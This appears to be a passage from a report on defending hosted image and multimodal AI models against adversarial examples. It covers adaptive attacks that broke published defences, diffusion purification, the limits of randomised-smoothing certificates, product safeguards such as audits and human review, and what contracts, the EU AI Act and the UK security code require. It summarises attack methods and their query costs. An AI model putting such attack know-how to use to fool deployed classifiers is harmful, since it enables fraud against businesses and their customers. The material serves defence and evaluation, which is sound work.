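If $T$ contains a step without a useful gradient, such as rounding, the attacker can compute the gradient as if that step did nothing. Adaptive attacks, which are designed around a particular defence, have a long record of success. Goodman and colleagues describe a test of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference. Seven worked by obscuring the gradient, and only adversarial training made a model significantly more robust. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), when researchers retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, most of the published figures were more than ten points too high.

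Purification has followed the same course. Its randomness and heavy computation make it hard to test properly, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an earlier evaluation that found researchers had overestimated its benefits. In *TARO* (2026), two standard purifiers fell to 0.0 percent robust accuracy under DiffBreak, an attack that spreads smooth changes over the picture because diffusion models tend not to remove them. *TARO*'s own purifier did much better, but the test used only 64 images, and nobody should rely on a new purifier until others have tried to break it.

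A purifier that fails to stop an attack can still make it take longer. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a weakened purifier using 64 images that the classifier had labelled correctly, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 14.1 percent. The attack ran for two days on two data-centre graphics processors. That is about an hour and a half of processor time per image, compared with under two minutes for PRAF-Attack, which fools undefended multimodal models.

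A hosted service has one advantage over the models in these tests, because the attacker doesn't know which cleaning step it uses. But as with ordinary preprocessing, the attacker can guess the step or use the service's answers to develop the attack. A provider evaluating its defence should therefore assume that the attacker knows how it works. It should also check how purification affects images that haven't been tampered with, because a diffusion model that redraws an image may remove details the customer wanted the hosted model to detect, such as a hairline crack or a serial number.

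### What a certificate covers

Unlike a test against attacks, randomised smoothing gives an actual guarantee. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The provider makes many copies of the picture, adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common label. If the model gives that label with probability at least $p$, and $p$ is above one half, then no perturbation with a Euclidean norm below

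$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The formula is the same as the earlier one for the distance to a flat boundary, because a flat boundary turns out to be the worst case for the smoothed model. The guarantee holds against any attacker, including one who has the weights.

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.326$, or about 1.16. Changing all 150,528 values of a colour image 224 pixels on a side by 16/255 gives a perturbation of length

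$$\frac{16}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 24.3$$

That is 21 times the certified radius. Smaller changes fare little better:

| Change to the picture | Euclidean norm | Inside a radius of 1.16? |
|---|---|---|
| One value from fully dark to fully bright | 1.0 | Yes |
| Every value by 1/255 | 1.5 | No |
| Every value by 4/255 | 6.1 | No |
| Every value by 16/255 | 24.3 | No |

The certificate doesn't cover changing every value by even the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. To cover the last row at the same $p$, the provider would need noise with a standard deviation of about 10.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would destroy the picture.

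Making the model more certain hardly helps, and the provider can only estimate its certainty, $p$, by running it repeatedly. If 1,000 noisy copies of an input all get the same label, the provider can be 99.9 percent confident of a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 copies the radius rises to 1.90, but a single customer request then requires 100,000 runs of the model. Noise of this strength also hides much of a photograph, so the provider has to train the model to handle it and will usually lose some accuracy.

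The guarantee doesn't cover changes outside the radius, though such changes aren't necessarily dangerous. For a hosted image service, it covers few of the attacks that matter. It doesn't cover most rotations or crops, which change a picture by far more than 1.16, and it guarantees only that the label stays the same, even if that label is wrong. It also assumes a fixed list of labels, whereas a multimodal model writes sentences. Smoothing suits a narrow classifier whose owner can run the model many times per decision and is mainly worried about very small changes. A provider that advertises "certified robustness" should state the norm, the radius and the share of pictures it covers.

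### Safeguards around the model

No available model resists every realistic perturbation, so much of the protection has to come from the rest of the product. Few companies could build a robust model themselves. Raff and colleagues cite a survey of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign staff to the task.

The simplest safeguard is to restrict who can get an answer from the model, for example by requiring a credit card or an access key. Getting past this barrier should cost an attacker more than fooling the model would. A provider that sells to anyone with a card can't raise the barrier very far, although verifying identities links an attack to a person. A customer can raise it further. For example, a shop can accept refund photographs only from accounts with a delivered order, so that a fraudster has to make a purchase for every new attempt.

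A provider can easily return less detail, but this protects less than it once did. Raff and colleagues suggest that a face-recognition service return only "match" or "no match". This slows an attacker who estimates gradients from scores, but the best label-only attacks now need about 20 queries, and transfer attacks need none. Honest customers also use the scores, often to decide which cases a person should look at. For many products, it is better for the provider to give the customer full scores and for the customer to show its own users only the decision.

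Frequent retraining can make a stored adversarial example useless. Raff and colleagues mention a quarterly schedule and cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of the model succeeded at most a third of the time. Three months may be too long, because most of the ALIF speech recordings described earlier still worked after that interval. Retraining doesn't help if callers can still choose the old version.

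Providers have practical reasons to keep old versions running. At the company that Evtimov and colleagues studied, other programs relied on the model's outputs following a certain pattern, and systems with stored results needed the old model until the new one had processed enough data, so vulnerabilities in models lasted a long time. Evtimov and colleagues found it more practical to leave the model unchanged and protect it with separate detection programs, which engineers could update as soon as they learned of an attack. Query monitoring, discussed earlier, is one example. Because a detection program is often a machine-learning model too, an attacker may be able to fool both at once, so detection is a temporary measure until the original model can be properly repaired.

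Audits help a company find out whether anyone is attacking it at all. Raff and colleagues recommend that companies take a random sample of the model's decisions and have people label those inputs again with care. If a company audits a share $a$ of its decisions and a fraudster succeeds $m$ times, the chance that at least one of his successes lands in the sample is

$$1-(1-a)^m$$

Auditing 2 percent of refunds would give a shop about a 64 percent chance of catching at least one of 50 fraudulent ones. Catching one is often enough, because the shop can then check that customer's other claims. The auditors must judge the original file, not the model's summary. The audit also helps the shop estimate how common attacks are, a figure that Raff and colleagues' cost model requires and few companies have.

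A second check can stop a wrong answer before it does harm. Evtimov and colleagues suggest using several models that check one another, though this helps less if the models tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose a picture fools each of two models 60 percent of the time. If the failures were independent, it would fool both 36 percent of the time, but with closely related image encoders the figure could be near 60 percent. In video, comparing a single model's labels across frames can serve as a similar check. Evtimov and colleagues saw physical adversarial objects fool a model in some frames and not in others, so a label that keeps changing may be a sign of an attack.

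Evidence from outside the picture, such as the purchase order in the invoice example, is better still because a perturbation cannot alter it. Raff and colleagues propose that the Chinese tax office that lost $77 million register people in person and give each a cryptographic key for signing invoices. For speaker verification, they suggest accepting calls only from a phone number the customer has already registered. An attacker would then have to steal a key or a phone as well as fool a model.

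Human review is the most expensive check, so companies should save it for decisions where an error costs a lot. If a review costs $h$, a share $p$ of the decisions are fraudulent and the reviewer catches a share $c$ of those, reviewing pays for amounts above

$$\frac{h}{p\,c}$$

If a review costs 2 dollars, 1 percent of claims are fraudulent and reviewers catch 80 percent of the fraud, a review saves more than it costs, on average, for claims above 250 dollars. Fraudsters who learn this threshold will stay below it, so the company should apply it to each customer's total over several months. Reviewers also need to see the picture before the model's answer, or they may just agree with the model.

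### Who can take which measure

| Measure | Provider | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Yes | Only for a model it trains and controls itself |
| Purification or smoothing | Yes | Can filter or resize pictures before sending them |
| Registration barriers | For accounts with the service | For users of its own product |
| Less detailed outputs | In the service's replies | In what its users see |
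| Retraining and updates | Yes | Can move to the new version promptly |
| Query monitoring | Yes | Can pass on an identifier for each visitor |
| Audits of a random sample | Of the model's labels, where customers allow it | Of labels and their consequences |
| Second independent check | Rarely, since it lacks the customer's records | Yes |
| Human review | Rarely | Yes |

A customer can usually change only the system around the model, but can still use the safeguards in the last three rows. These work however the attacker fooled the model, whether with a computed perturbation, a cropped picture or a deepfake. But every customer has to build them separately, and a small website that publishes whatever the filter passes is the least likely to do so.

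Cooperation between providers and customers would help most with testing. Goodman and colleagues adapted Microsoft's secure development process to hosted models. In their version, developers and testers learn about the attacks at the design stage, programmers add defences, testers measure robustness before release, and operators look for attacks afterwards. The process assigns no task to the release itself, when a provider could tell customers what it had tested. A customer choosing a service could reasonably ask which perturbation sizes and edits the provider tried, whether its testers knew the defence, how much notice it gives before changing a model, and where to report a suspected attack.

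### Responsibility in contracts

Cloud companies usually divide security duties under what they call shared responsibility. AWS, for example, secures the machines and services it runs, and customers secure what they build on them. Adversarial examples don't fit this division neatly, because they exploit a weakness in the provider's model but cause a loss when the customer acts on the model's answer.

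Terms of service tend to place that decision with the customer. Under OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024, for example, users had to evaluate outputs for accuracy and use human review where appropriate. Such a clause covers errors provoked by an attacker as well as accidental ones. Unless a contract provides otherwise, the company that paid the doctored invoice will probably bear the loss, even though it could neither inspect nor repair the model. Large customers may negotiate different terms, but small ones generally accept the standard terms, so their realistic protection is to check invoices before paying them.

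### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It covers accidental faults and deliberate attacks in separate paragraphs. The paragraph on attacks calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which it identifies as adversarial examples or model evasion. It sets no perturbation size or success rate, and "where appropriate" leaves room to rely on safeguards outside the model.

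The paragraph refers to "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's outputs. A supplier has permission to submit an invoice, so it is again unclear whether anyone broke in. The sensible reading is that permission to send a file doesn't include permission to choose the system's answer, because otherwise the mention of adversarial examples would have little effect.

Article 15 covers only high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, scoring individuals' creditworthiness and some kinds of biometric identification. The second is AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. Many of the deployments most exposed to adversarial examples are in neither group. The list doesn't include ordinary content moderation or invoice reading, and it expressly excludes biometric systems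 that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as those banks use for remote identity checks.

The duties also do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, The National Law Review reported that month. The law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system on a hosted model can therefore be the provider, with the duties of Article 15, while the company that hosts the model is its supplier. Article 25 requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the bank needs to comply. For a high-risk system, this gives the customer a legal basis for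 asking how the hosted model performs under attack. A company that only uses a finished high-risk system is a "deployer", which must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works.

### A security standard that names both sides

Official guidance on AI security covers the deployments that the Act does not. The UK government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025, and ETSI, a European standards organisation, based its specification TS 104 223 on it later that year. The code is for "developers", who create a model or system, and "system operators", who build one into their own organisation's work. A hosting company is normally a developer and its customer is a system operator, though a company can be both.

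The code asks both developers and operators to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs. A developer that gives outside customers access to a model should add controls to prevent attacks through that access, such as limits on the rate of queries. It should also test models before release, share the findings with operators and supply security updates. Operators should keep logs and check them for signs that the system no longer behaves as intended.

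This division fits the evidence well. The hosting company takes on the duties that need the weights or the query logs, and the customer watches what happens after the answer arrives. The division leaves open how robust a model has to be, and who pays if the invoice still gets through when both sides have done their part.
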